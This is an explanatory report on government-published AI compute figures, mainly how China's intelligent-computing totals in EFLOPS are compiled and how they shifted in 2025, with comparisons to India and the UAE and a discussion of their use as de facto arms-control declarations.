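# Published national compute figures and sovereign AI announcements as declarations of AI capacity

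## What a published compute figure says and what a declaration needs

Governments publish figures for the computing hardware ("compute") that their countries have, or plan to have, for artificial intelligence. The figures appear in press briefings, answers to parliament and investment announcements, and officials write them mainly for voters, investors and domestic industry. No treaty requires these figures, but other governments can still read them as rough statements of how much compute a country has.

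The figures come in very different forms. China had 2,592 EFLOPS of "intelligent computing" capacity at the end of September 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing expected to top 90 pct of total computing capacity* (2026). Intelligent computing is the official Chinese term for capacity from AI chips rather than general-purpose servers and supercomputers, and one EFLOPS (exaflops) is 10^18 arithmetic operations per second. In March 2026, an Indian minister told parliament that a government programme had "onboarded" 38,231 GPUs, the processors that do most AI work, according to IANS's *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38000 GPUs* (2026). The Emirati and American presidents presented a plan for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025).

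China's figure is a computing speed, India's is a count of chips under contract, and the UAE's is the electrical power for a site that is still largely a plan, so nobody can rank the three countries from these numbers alone.

### Why compute is a candidate for declaration

AI chips are physical goods that come from very few suppliers, so their sales leave records. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that frontier AI chips need. Three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the lithography machines. The research group Epoch AI, whose data the paper uses, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Of the rest, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China as a whole, and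 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or to owners it could not identify.

It is easier to find out who owns a chip than where it is. The data centres that Epoch AI has located house only 15 per cent of those chips, although its survey covered only large, conspicuous sites. Satellites reliably detect facilities that draw more than about 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. A declaration could supply the missing locations. Koopmanschap and Barten expect members of any future agreement to declare most existing hardware when they join, with detection used only for whatever they leave out.

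Counting chips is useful because training a frontier model, one near the limit of current ability, takes tens of thousands of them or more, running together for weeks or months. A country without that hardware can't train such a model at home.

One can reasonably object that hardware is a poor proxy for what a country can do with AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear weapons need large physical infrastructure, whereas advances in AI can come from small laboratories and clusters. In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million GPU-hours for the main training of its V3 model, a figure cited in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026). A cluster of 2,000 chips can supply that in about two months. A national total therefore gives a rough ceiling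 on how much training a country can do at once, but shows almost nothing about what any one developer is training. If the compute needed for dangerous abilities keeps falling, as Koopmanschap and Barten think it may, the ceiling will become less informative too.

### Declarations and confidence-building measures

A declaration is an official statement of holdings or activities that a state makes so that other states can rely on it. The model comes from arms control. The Chemical Weapons Convention defines what counts as a chemical weapon and how to report it. Within 30 days of joining, each member must declare the location, quantity and detailed inventory of any chemical weapons it owns, and international inspectors then check the declaration on site.

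A de facto declaration has none of that. It is a figure that a government publishes for domestic or commercial reasons and that other states can read as a declaration. Examples include China's EFLOPS figure, India's GPU count and the UAE's gigawatt figure.

A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as sharing information, meant to reduce mistrust or miscalculation between states. The practice dates from the Cold War and, unlike traditional arms control, aims at transparency and cooperation instead of agreed limits. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) applies it to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. The paper came out of a workshop hosted by OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab. Its examples of older measures include hotlines for nuclear crises, reports on arms transfers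 and the exchange of data on troop movements under the Treaty on Conventional Forces in Europe.

For AI, the workshop proposed crisis hotlines, incident sharing, documents describing a model's limits and test results, watermarks on AI-made content, joint red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and table-top exercises, and shared datasets and evaluations. None of these measures requires a state to declare its hardware. Shoker and colleagues note that states are often reluctant to join security arrangements that require much transparency about national capabilities, so states might resist a request for such a declaration. They also warn that adversaries may have reasons to exaggerate or under-report what their models can do. A government can likewise be tempted to exaggerate its compute total to investors and to under-report it to foreign export-control officials.

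Later proposals have moved towards hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends that governments start tracking AI chips now and require large compute providers to report the locations of their data centres, though only to domestic regulators. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that the United States and China tell each other where their major AI data centres are, both to lay diplomatic ground for later verification and to help each side judge whether the other is getting close to catastrophically dangerous systems. The most demanding scheme is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that would gather nearly all AI chips into declared, monitored facilities. It says checking should be straightforward for large data centres, since intelligence agencies probably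 already know where they are.

None of this is in force. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* described international compute proposals as still conceptual or in early negotiation. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* predicts that US-China talks will focus on narrow confidence-building measures, beginning with cybersecurity and biological misuse rather than compute. Tsinghua CISS, a Chinese university institute, names the same two starting points. For now, most of the available information about national compute comes from figures that governments publish for their own reasons.

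### Four units

Chips are the simplest unit, but they are uneven. India's pool mixes processors from several makers, and each chip adds one to the count regardless of its price. In *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026), Business Standard quotes an official who explained the scheme using hourly prices of 168 rupees for an AMD MI300X and 57 rupees for an Intel Gaudi 2.

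Megawatts measure the electrical power a site can draw. Developers need power contracts years before they need chips, so this is usually the first figure available for a large project. It may cover only the computers or the whole site, including cooling, and announcements often don't specify which. It also doesn't reflect the age of the chips, and newer chips do far more work per watt.

A funding commitment comes even earlier. The European Union, for example, has committed roughly €7 billion to its EuroHPC supercomputing programme for 2021–2027, according to *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov, 2025). Such a budget has to cover much besides chips, and how much computing it buys depends on the year of purchase.

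Operations per second come closest to what matters for AI because they measure how fast the hardware can calculate. China uses this unit, though with varying prefixes. Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) summarises a National Data Administration report that put the country's total at the end of 2025 at 1.59 million PFLOPS, or 1,590 EFLOPS. The prefixes are easy to convert, but it is harder to adjust for the size of an "operation", which is not fixed.

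### One chip, several speeds

Computers store numbers in formats of different lengths. FP64 uses 64 bits per number and keeps about sixteen significant digits, which weather and physics simulations often need. FP32, FP16 and FP8 use 32, 16 and 8 bits. Neural networks work well with less precise numbers, so developers train and run them mostly in the shorter formats, and chip designers devote the most circuitry to those formats.

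Sparsity also doubles the advertised speed of recent Nvidia chips. If two of every four neighbouring values in a model are zero, the chips can skip them and finish in half the time. Many real workloads never use this feature.

Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022 and became the usual yardstick for AI chips, has these peak speeds in its SXM version, in trillions of operations per second (TFLOPS):

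| Number format | Without sparsity | With sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 34 (67 on the chip's matrix units) | not offered |
| FP32 | 67 | not offered |
| FP16 | 989 | 1,979 |
| FP8 | 1,979 | 3,958 |

The largest of these H100 figures is about 116 times the smallest. One EFLOPS therefore requires about 29,400 H100s in FP64, 1,010 in FP16, or 250 in FP8 with sparsity. The Chinese announcements of the 2,592 EFLOPS don't specify a number format, so the total could equal about 2.6 million H100s at FP16 without sparsity or about 650,000 at FP8 with sparsity.

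Analysts compare chips using the H100-equivalent, which is a chip's peak speed divided by an H100's in the same number format. Nvidia's older A100 reaches 312 TFLOPS in FP16, so it counts as 0.32 of an H100. The format must match because the ratio may differ between formats, and some formats don't exist on both chips. The A100 has no FP8 circuits, and the H100 has none for the 4-bit format that vendors advertise for newer chips.

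All of these are peak speeds, which hardware does not sustain. Meta reported getting 38 to 43 per cent of the peak when training its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 H100s. Every system loses some speed to some degree, so this distorts comparisons less than a missing number format does.

### From target to allocated hardware

A government can announce the same hardware several times over, from the first target to the day a researcher logs in. Seven stages are worth keeping apart, with one example of each:

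- Targeted: China's industry ministry wants 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030, according to TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026).
- Funded: India's cabinet approved 103.7 billion rupees for its AI programme in March 2024, of which the body running it had received 4 billion, or 3.9 per cent, by February 2026, as the blog veda.ng reports from a parliamentary annex.
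- Licensed: in September 2025 the US government allowed Microsoft to ship chips equivalent to 60,400 A100s to the UAE.
- Delivered: two months later Microsoft put the chips it already had in the UAE at the equivalent of 21,500 A100s.
- Installed: in July 2026 China's industry ministry reported that 71.4 per cent of the country's data-centre racks held equipment.
- Operating: Japan's ABCI 3.0, a public supercomputer with 6,128 Nvidia H200 chips, opened to users in January 2025.
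- Allocated: India had granted 9.3 million GPU-hours to 237 projects by August 2026, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026).

The stages are easy to confuse, even for the people who report them. The Chinese text of the July statement, in Xinhua's *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (2026), uses the term 上架率, the share of racks that are filled. Xinhua's English version, *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026), translates this as "overall utilization rate". An analyst with only the English text would conclude that the machines are busy 71 per cent of the time, which the ministry had not claimed.

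India's word "onboarded" falls between the stages. An onboarded GPU is one that a private provider has contracted to offer through the government's compute portal, whether or not anyone has installed it or is using it. The number of GPUs onboarded can therefore be much higher than the number in use. If all 38,231 GPUs ran at once, they would use up the 9.3 million granted hours in about ten days. Projects draw their hours over a longer period and providers can have other customers, so this calculation doesn't show how many chips are idle, but it fits a senior official's statement to Business Standard in October 2026 that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now".

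One project can also be at several stages at once. The 5-gigawatt Emirati plan includes a 1-gigawatt cluster on which work began in May 2025, and the cluster's first 200 megawatts are due to operate in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. Most people quote the 5-gigawatt figure, but it is the least settled, because the UAE has been revising the whole plan after the Iran war, according to six people cited by Reuters in The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

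### Six questions for every figure

Besides the status and unit of any compute figure, a reader should ask who issued it, whose hardware it covers, what date it applies to, and whether an outsider can check it.

The person quoted with a figure is not always its issuer. Xinhua's November report gives the 2,592 EFLOPS figure alongside remarks by the vice-president of a research centre at an industry conference. *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (周 and 赵, 2026) reports that Xie Cun, who heads the industry ministry's information and communications administration, had already given it at a government press briefing on 20 October. The figure is therefore an official statement by a responsible ministry, which a conference talk would not be.

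A compute figure may cover a public pool, one site, or all the hardware in the country. Prabhakar and colleagues, who compared eight jurisdictions, treat public supercomputers, private company clusters and commercial cloud regions separately because each gives a different kind of access. They list documented facilities but do not add them into national totals, since companies rarely disclose a full inventory. Ownership also complicates what a figure covers. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, suggest dividing the compute a nation controls by all the compute available to it. This ratio would be hard to calculate for the Abu Dhabi campus, where an Emirati company leads a consortium with American partners.

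The date of a compute figure matters because the stock grows so fast. China's total rose by 19 per cent between the end of June and the end of September 2026. The Indian government's Digital India site still listed "more than 38 thousand GPUs" in November, the same number as in March, although a bidding round for 10,000 more was under way.

Applied to the three figures from the start, the questions give these answers:

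| | China, 2,592 EFLOPS | India, 38,231 GPUs | UAE, 5 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who issued it? | Industry ministry | IT minister of state, to parliament | Emirati and US governments |
| Whose hardware? | The whole country's | Private providers' chips on a public portal | One campus |
| At what date? | End of September 2026 | March 2026 | May 2025, under revision since |
| At what status? | Presented as existing; operating share not stated | Contracted | Planned, with work begun on 1 gigawatt |
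| In what unit? | Operations per second, number format not stated | Chips of mixed models | Electrical power |
| Can an outsider check it? | Hardly, without a list of sites or chips | In part, from tender results | In part, from satellite images as building proceeds |

The published description of ABCI 3.0 is much more complete. It gives the number and model of its chips, a peak of 6.22 EFLOPS, the number format (FP16) and the month it opened. Dividing the peak by the 6,128 chips gives 1,015 TFLOPS each. The chips are H200s, which calculate at the same speed as H100s, and the result is within 3 per cent of the FP16 speed without sparsity in the H100 table. Any reader can therefore confirm that the operator did not use sparsity to double the figure. The check still relies on the operator's chip count, and it covers a single machine, which is much easier to describe than a country's compute.

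Most of the published figures come from five cases. Only China's government regularly gives a total for the whole country, so its figure is the broadest and the hardest to break down. India counts the GPUs that private companies offer to start-ups and universities at subsidised prices. The United Kingdom has promised a twentyfold increase in the capacity of its public AI supercomputers by 2030, measured in "AI exaflops", its own name for peak speed in a low-precision number format. The European Union plans "AI gigafactories", sites of about 100,000 advanced chips each. The Gulf states announce power capacity in megawatts first and chips later, and the chips need US export licences.

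## How China's national computing total is compiled

Four sources publish totals for China's AI computing capacity. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which oversees telecoms and data centres, announces the figure that most news reports use. In September 2026 its chief engineer, Zhong Zhihong, put the total at 2,185 EFLOPS at the end of June, up 177 per cent from a year earlier, according to 每经网's *我国实现一体化算力统筹监测* (2026). The ministry's think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), does much of the statistical work and has published its formula. The National Data Administration, a newer agency in charge of data policy, issues totals in PFLOPS. IDC, a market-research firm, and Inspur, a Chinese server maker, publish the fourth total in an annual report.

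Official media quote the commercial figure much as they quote the government's. In February 2025 the Communist Party's main newspaper, the People's Daily, reported that China had reached 725.3 EFLOPS in 2024, up 74.1 per cent, and credited IDC and Inspur (人民日报, *智能算力规模增长超七成释放啥信号*, 2025). CAICT later gave 788 EFLOPS for June 2025. The two figures come from different producers and probably from different methods, so the small gap between them is not good evidence that growth had almost stopped.

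### The shipment formula

CAICT's best-documented method starts from sales. It first appeared in CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021), which multiplied shipments of AI chips by their average speed. The next edition, CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index (2022)* (2022), replaced chips with AI servers, which are machines that contain such chips. Since then the formula has been:

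*intelligent compute = sum over the last six years of (AI servers shipped in the year × average speed of an AI server in that year)*

The six years come from asset-allocation standards, which generally set a server's service life at that length. CAICT treats ordinary servers the same way, estimates supercomputers from published rankings and manufacturers' data, and adds up the three parts. The total excludes personal computers, phones and small edge devices, as well as Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan.

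The appendix to CAICT's *中国算力发展指数白皮书 (2023 年)* (2023) specifies a number format for each part of the total: FP16 for AI servers, FP32 for ordinary servers and FP64 for supercomputers. CAICT then converts everything to FP32. This official estimate relies on commercial shipment data from IDC, Gartner and other market researchers.

For 2021, CAICT counted 500,000 AI servers over six years and 104 EFLOPS of intelligent compute. Dividing 104 × 10^18 operations per second by 500,000 gives 2.08 × 10^14, or 208 TFLOPS per server. The same division works for 2022 and for 2023, the latest year in CAICT's *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书（2024 年）* (2025):

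| Year | AI servers shipped over six years | Intelligent compute (FP32) | Implied average per server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 500,000 | 104 EFLOPS | 208 TFLOPS |
| 2022 | 820,000 | 178.5 EFLOPS | 218 TFLOPS |
| 2023 | 1,140,000 | 289.4 EFLOPS | 254 TFLOPS |

The server counts are slightly inconsistent. CAICT reports shipments of 280,000 AI servers in 2022. Adding these to the 500,000 counted for 2021 gives 780,000, and removing the oldest year from the six-year window would lower that total, yet the six-year count for 2022 is 820,000. CAICT's original wording was "exceeded 500,000", so it may have rounded down heavily or later revised the older shipments. If the true count for 2021 was 540,000, the average falls from 208 to 193 TFLOPS.

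The conversion from FP16 to FP32 matters more, and the published method doesn't give the factor. Nvidia's A100, the leading AI chip of 2021, reaches 312 TFLOPS in FP16 and 19.5 in FP32, a ratio of 16. If CAICT had used that ratio, an average of 208 TFLOPS per server in FP32 would mean 3,328 in FP16, more than a top-end server with eight A100s could deliver (2,496). An average across six years of mostly older and cheaper machines can't be that high. If CAICT instead halved the FP16 speed, because a 32-bit number is twice as long, the average server ran at 416 TFLOPS in FP16, about a third more than a single A100. That is plausible, so a factor of two is the better guess, but any error in it would carry through to the national total.

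### What shipments miss

The formula assumes that every server lasts six years, so a machine scrapped after four years stays in the total for two more, and one still running in its seventh year drops out. This probably caused little error in the years CAICT published. Of the 1.14 million AI servers in the 2023 count, about 840,000 had shipped in the previous three years, so few were old enough for retirement to matter.

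New servers are a bigger problem. The total rose by 111 EFLOPS in 2023, so servers shipped that year must have supplied at least 38 per cent of it. A machine that left the factory in December counts in full, even if it is still in a warehouse or waiting for a power connection. When sales are growing fast, the formula therefore measures purchases more closely than working capacity. It may also miss chips that reached China through channels that market researchers don't track.

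The formula also does not show where the hardware is. CAICT divides the national total among provinces according to who buys the servers. By that measure, Beijing, Guangdong, Zhejiang, Shanghai and Jiangsu took 90 per cent of the AI-server market in 2022. Many of the buyers are internet companies with headquarters on the coast, and they can install machines in the interior, where land and electricity are cheaper. When CAICT counts data centres instead, the inland regions of Inner Mongolia and Guizhou rank among the top ten.

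An advantage of the method is that outsiders can repeat it. A foreign analyst can buy the same shipment data and apply the formula without help from Beijing, and CAICT itself applies it to other countries. It estimated that China had 45 per cent of the world's intelligent compute in 2021 and the United States 28 per cent. For 2023, it estimated that the United States had 43 per cent and China 33 per cent. These comparisons depend on the quality of the shipment data for each country, and a large company that designs its own chips is harder to track through server sales.

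The IDC and Inspur estimate is not an independent check on CAICT's. CAICT takes shipment data from IDC, so errors in IDC's records could affect both estimates. Inspur was also the largest seller of AI servers in China in 2022 and 2023 by CAICT's ranking, so it has a commercial interest in showing market growth. The growth rate in the People's Daily implies a commercial total of about 417 EFLOPS for 2023, compared with CAICT's 289. The article doesn't give the number format, and a difference in format could explain the whole gap.

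In the commercial report, IDC forecast growth of 43 per cent in 2025 and a doubling between 2024 and 2026, to about 1,450 EFLOPS. The National Data Administration's total for the end of 2025 was already 1,590 EFLOPS, after a jump in the official figures that year.

### Adding up the data centres

CAICT's second method starts from buildings. It adds the computing capacity of all data centres to that of all "intelligent computing centres", which are sites built for AI, and calls the result infrastructure compute. Its papers credit these totals to MIIT data. CAICT printed both series side by side for three years, with ordinary servers and AI servers together:

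| Year | From equipment shipped (CAICT estimate) | From data centres (MIIT data) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 202 EFLOPS | 140 EFLOPS | 62 EFLOPS |
| 2022 | 302 EFLOPS | 180 EFLOPS | 122 EFLOPS |
| 2023 | 435 EFLOPS | 230 EFLOPS | 205 EFLOPS |

The equipment total was 1.4 times the data-centre total in 2021 and 1.9 times in 2023. CAICT presents the two as complementary views and doesn't reconcile them.

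The difference must lie largely in the AI servers. In 2023 the total for all servers in data centres was 230 EFLOPS, less than the 289 EFLOPS that the shipment formula gave for AI servers alone. A shortage of servers in the data centres can't explain the difference, because CAICT reports more than 25 million in use there at the end of 2023, whereas manufacturers had shipped about 23 million servers of all kinds in the previous six years.

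Several things could explain the gap in AI compute between the two counts. Some servers had shipped but weren't yet running. Others were in company facilities or small server rooms outside the ministry's statistics. The two methods may also convert chip performance differently. Both totals are labelled FP32, but if data-centre operators reported their chips' actual FP32 speed, an A100 would count for 19.5 TFLOPS, whereas halving its FP16 speed gives 156. That difference alone could produce a gap of this size, even if both methods covered the same chips. The published papers don't show which explanation is right, and more than one may be.

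By January 2025 CAICT had dropped infrastructure compute from the index it uses to rank provinces, partly because of data availability, but it still published the national figure of 230 EFLOPS. The government nevertheless put more effort into the data-centre method after that.

### Where the ministry's current figure comes from

The ministry's announcements of 2,185 and 2,592 EFLOPS don't describe a method, but the second figure is almost certainly in FP16. The first announcement reported growth of 177 per cent from a year earlier, which implies a total of about 789 EFLOPS in June 2025. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告 (2025 年)* (2025) gives 788 EFLOPS for that date and names the format as FP16. The National Data Administration used the same format for March 2026, when it reported 1.88 million PFLOPS, or 1,880 EFLOPS, according to CGTN (2026). None of these sources mentions sparsity, so some operators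 may have reported speeds that include it.

CAICT took the 788 EFLOPS figure from another of its publications, a "comprehensive computing power index", and printed it next to the number of data-centre racks in use. The 2023 white paper said an earlier edition of that index differed from its own work because the index dealt with infrastructure. The ministry's current figure therefore appears to come from the count of data centres rather than from the separate shipment formula.

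The claim that the figure comes from a data-centre count is an inference, and the figure's size doesn't confirm it. In January 2025 CAICT forecast that intelligent compute would pass 1,000 EFLOPS in FP32 by 2026. If the conversion factor is two, that is more than 2,000 EFLOPS in FP16, so the shipment formula could have produced a similar number. The evidence for the data-centre count is the documentary record and two official surveys of data centres in 2025.

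The two agencies also seem to use the same data. The National Data Administration's totals for December 2025 and March 2026, followed by the ministry's for June and September, rise by 16 to 19 per cent each quarter, with no break where the source changes.

The change of series makes comparisons with older figures unreliable. The 230 EFLOPS for 2023 covered all computing, measured in FP32, while the 2,592 EFLOPS covers only AI computing, measured in FP16, so the elevenfold difference between them does not measure growth.

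### What operators have to report

Documents from Shanghai show how the data-centre count works in practice. In January 2025 the city's economic commission passed on an instruction from MIIT to register computing centres for its 2024 survey. The notice from 上海市经济信息化委 (2025) required operators to enter every site of more than 100 standard racks individually in an online register. A standard rack is 2.5 kilowatts, so the threshold is about 250 kilowatts. Smaller sites can still matter, because a server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts and up to 200 such chips could fit below the threshold.

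A broader survey followed in April 2025, this time on behalf of MIIT, the National Data Administration and the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency. *上海市经济和信息化委员会关于开展本市算力摸底工作的通知* (上海市经济信息化委, 2025) sets out its terms. Operators had to describe their sites, whether built, under construction or planned, as they stood at midnight on 31 March. The form covered investment, computing capacity, the number of chips and the share made in China, the proportion of racks filled, and the planned energy efficiency.

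The Chinese government therefore collects much of what a proper declaration would contain, including the chip counts that outsiders lack, but it publishes only totals. The notice forbids companies to disclose or sell the survey data to anyone. A total can also combine finished sites with those under construction, as does the 62 EFLOPS figure that CAICT quotes for Shenzhen. Officials could use the survey form to separate the two in the national total, but the announcements don't indicate whether they do.

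The survey's accuracy depends on what operators report. Shanghai made each company responsible for its own entries and promised to trace errors to their source. It also gave companies only five days from the date of the notice to deliver two stamped paper copies and a USB stick, which leaves little time to count chips across many sites. Local governments and companies may also want their capacity to look large when subsidies or prestige are at stake, and the notice doesn't mention site inspections.

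### From surveys to automatic monitoring

This kind of survey goes out of date within months, and the government has begun to add automatic monitoring. There are two national platforms, which are easy to confuse.

MIIT's China Computing Power Platform hosts the register of sites and an online marketplace for computing. Ten provincial-level regions connected their own platforms to it in August 2025 (Zhu, 2025, *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform*). In September 2026 the ministry announced that the platform had achieved integrated monitoring nationwide, but *我国实现一体化算力统筹监测* (林, 2026) describes an orderly effort to connect all 31 provincial-level regions without saying how many have finished. The same article lists problems that China's computing build-out has faced, including an unclear picture of existing resources and monitoring that lags behind events.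 These problems may have made earlier totals less reliable.

The National Data Administration has its own platform that monitors computing capacity and dispatches work to it. In March 2026 the platform covered 1.37 million of the country's 1.88 million PFLOPS, about 72 per cent, according to CGTN. By late August it monitored 1.45 million PFLOPS, according to 第一财经's *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026), which still calls the platform a trial and verification platform.

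The platform's coverage has grown more slowly than national capacity. It rose by 80,000 PFLOPS in the five months to August, while the national total rose by about 305,000 in the three months to June. The platform's August coverage was 66 per cent of the ministry's June total, though the dates don't match exactly. At least a third of the reported national capacity was still outside the platform, so the total must depend on surveys or estimates for the rest.

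Automatic reporting could improve on surveys, which record hardware on one chosen day and often rely on the operator's own summary. A daily feed would show when clusters start work or go offline, and officials could compare the capacity an operator claims with the jobs it runs. They could then spot a site that reports 5 EFLOPS but never runs a job larger than 1 EFLOPS. Some cities already have the technical means. For example, the interface specification of Xiamen's municipal platform, 厦门市算力调度服务平台 (2025), provides for daily reports of basic and business indicators.

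Even so, a feed is only as reliable as the software that sends it, which runs on the operator's machines. Joining a platform can also be voluntary. In 2026, Shanghai's data bureau and telecoms regulator invited computing suppliers to become partners of the city's platforms (上海市数据局、上海市通信管理局, 2026). Applicants promise to connect and to report the type and scale of their hardware. Companies with capacity to rent out have more to gain from this than companies that use all their chips for their own models. Foreign governments may most want to know about the clusters of the second group.

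### How much of the capacity stands idle

The national total measures peak speed, and nobody publishes how much of it is in use. CAICT came closest in its November 2025 report, which found that the load on AI data centres varied widely but gave no national average. The report said that centres built by local governments and state-owned investment companies most needed to become more useful, and it criticised a habit of putting construction before operation.

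Its examples of individual centres are mostly success stories. A centre in Ningbo reported a utilisation rate above 80 per cent, and one in Lichuan, a small city in Hubei, said it was more than 80 per cent full within three months of launching a new AI service. CAICT chose these sites to show good practice, so they are weak evidence about the typical centre.

A much lower figure comes from Fang Lei, chairman of the cloud provider 九章云极, who said that apart from developers of foundation models, most customers rarely use more than 20 per cent of their GPU capacity in a single line of business. He compared them to someone who rents a car for a month and drives it for two or three days (王 and 杨, 2026, *九章云极董事长方磊：从一度电到“一度算力” 寻找智能时代的计量标尺*). Fang's company charges by the amount of computing a customer consumes, so he has a reason to describe ordinary rentals as wasteful. His estimate also concerns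 how much customers use the GPUs they rent, which may differ from the share of a data centre that is rented out.

Even chips in use run below their peak speed. CAICT surveyed operators about model FLOPS utilisation, the share of a cluster's theoretical speed that goes into useful calculation during training. It found that 40 to 50 per cent counts as fairly good, and that most clusters do worse. Idle time reduces output further, so a cluster that trains models 80 per cent of the time at 45 per cent of its peak delivers 36 per cent of the figure in the national total. Foreign clusters also lose speed during training, so China would be at a particular disadvantage only if its chips stood idle for longer.

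China can have idle centres and a shortage of high-end computing at the same time because the national total adds up sites that can't do the same work. CAICT says that training a large foundation model takes a cluster of about 10,000 chips, with a speed measured in EFLOPS. A centre of a few hundred PFLOPS suits adapting existing models or answering users' requests. Wuhan's AI computing centre has 400 PFLOPS, while China Mobile's cluster in Harbin has 6,930. Seventeen centres like Wuhan's would add nearly as much to the national total as Harbin's cluster does, but a developer could not simply train one large model across all of them.

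That limit may be loosening. China Unicom has tested training across sites 300 kilometres apart and reported keeping more than 95 per cent of the performance of a single cluster. China Mobile reported over 98 per cent for a 70-billion-parameter model. Both network operators ran their trials on dedicated high-speed links, which most small local centres don't have.

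## The 2025 change in China's series and the 2030 target

China's official figure for intelligent computing rose from 90 EFLOPS at the end of 2024 to 748 EFLOPS in the first quarter of 2025. Most of that eightfold rise came from a change in how officials measured capacity, and only a small part can have come from new machines. Treating the figures as one continuous series therefore greatly overstates China's growth.

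The industry ministry (MIIT) issued both figures. China Daily's *China charging ahead in computing power* (2025) reported the first, and People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *Intelligent Computing Leadership, Computing Power Network Collaboration, and Green, Low-Carbon Development* (2025) reported the second. Xiong Jijun, a vice-minister, gave the next figure in a speech in August 2025, according to 环球网's *2025中国算力大会:截至今年6月底智能算力规模达788EFLOPS* (2025). Since then the ministry and the National Data Administration (NDA) have both announced totals, including the ministry's for March 2026 (Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS*, 2026) and the NDA's for July (高 and 向's *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS*, 2026).

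| Date | EFLOPS | Issuer | Number format | Change since previous figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 90 | MIIT | FP32, going by the total that includes it | |
| March 2025 | 748 | MIIT | None given | +731% in three months |
| June 2025 | 788 | MIIT | None given; FP16 according to CAICT | +5% in three months |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | NDA | FP16 | +102% in six months |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | MIIT | None given | +18% in three months |
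| June 2026 | 2,185 | MIIT | None given | +16% in three months |
| July 2026 | 2,450 | NDA | FP16 | +12% in one month |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | MIIT | None given | +6% in two months |

If capacity had grown at a steady rate from June to September, it would have stood at about 2,310 EFLOPS at the end of July, 6 per cent below the NDA's figure for that month. Either operators switched on an unusual amount of hardware in July, or the two agencies' counts differ by several per cent. The NDA's national monitoring platform covers only 59 per cent of the capacity in its July total.

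### What happened in early 2025

The figures before and after the jump use different number formats. The NDA's annual report for 2024, *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025), gives 280 EFLOPS in FP32 for all computing at the end of that year. That total included the 90 EFLOPS of intelligent computing. The June 2025 figure of 788 EFLOPS is in FP16, and the March figure almost certainly is too, because it is only 5 per cent lower.

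The number of standard data-centre racks in use in China rose by at most 16 per cent, from more than 9 million at the end of 2024 to 10.43 million in the first quarter of 2025. Racks also hold ordinary servers, so AI hardware could have grown faster, but it is unlikely to have grown eightfold. Adding 658 EFLOPS in FP16 in one quarter would have taken about 665,000 H100s, which US export rules barred from China.

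Commercial data suggest that most of the hardware already existed. The ministry's March figure is only 3 per cent above IDC and Inspur's 725 EFLOPS for 2024, though the close match may be partly luck because IDC and the ministry count differently. CAICT's estimate from shipments was also much higher than the ministry's figure, at 289 EFLOPS in FP32 for 2023 compared with the ministry's 90 a year later.

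The change in number format might explain the whole jump, depending on how officials calculated the old FP32 figure. If they halved FP16 speeds, the 90 EFLOPS would become 180 in FP16, and a fourfold gap would remain. If they instead added up the chips' actual FP32 speeds, the conversion factor would be much larger: 16 for the A100, 8 for Nvidia's older V100 and 3.4 for the H20, a chip Nvidia made for China to comply with the export rules. A mixed stock of such chips could easily average seven or eight, enough to account for the jump.

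A wider count may also have contributed. The 748 EFLOPS figure is for the quarter that ended on the reference date of the government's national survey. If the figure came from that survey, it may include sites that earlier counts missed. No one can separate the effect of a wider count from that of the new format using the published figures.

The changeover was confusing. The newspaper article that reported 748 EFLOPS describes this as 35 per cent of the country's total computing power, which would make the total 2,137 EFLOPS, although the national total had been 280 EFLOPS three months earlier. The 35 per cent probably comes from the old FP32 series, in which intelligent computing's share was 32 per cent at the end of 2024. If the old total had reached about 290 EFLOPS by March, 35 per cent of it would be about 101 EFLOPS. The reported 748 EFLOPS is 7.4 times that amount, which is close to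 the conversion factor needed to explain the jump.

Another figure in the same article fits neither series. The country's eight designated computing hubs had 215.5 EFLOPS, of which 80.8 per cent, or 174 EFLOPS, was intelligent. The intelligent portion is almost twice the old national figure but only 23 per cent of the new one. In July 2026, the NDA attributed over 85 per cent of national capacity to the hubs and three smaller zones. The hubs can hardly have grown that much faster than everywhere else in 16 months, so the earlier number probably covered fewer sites or used a different format.

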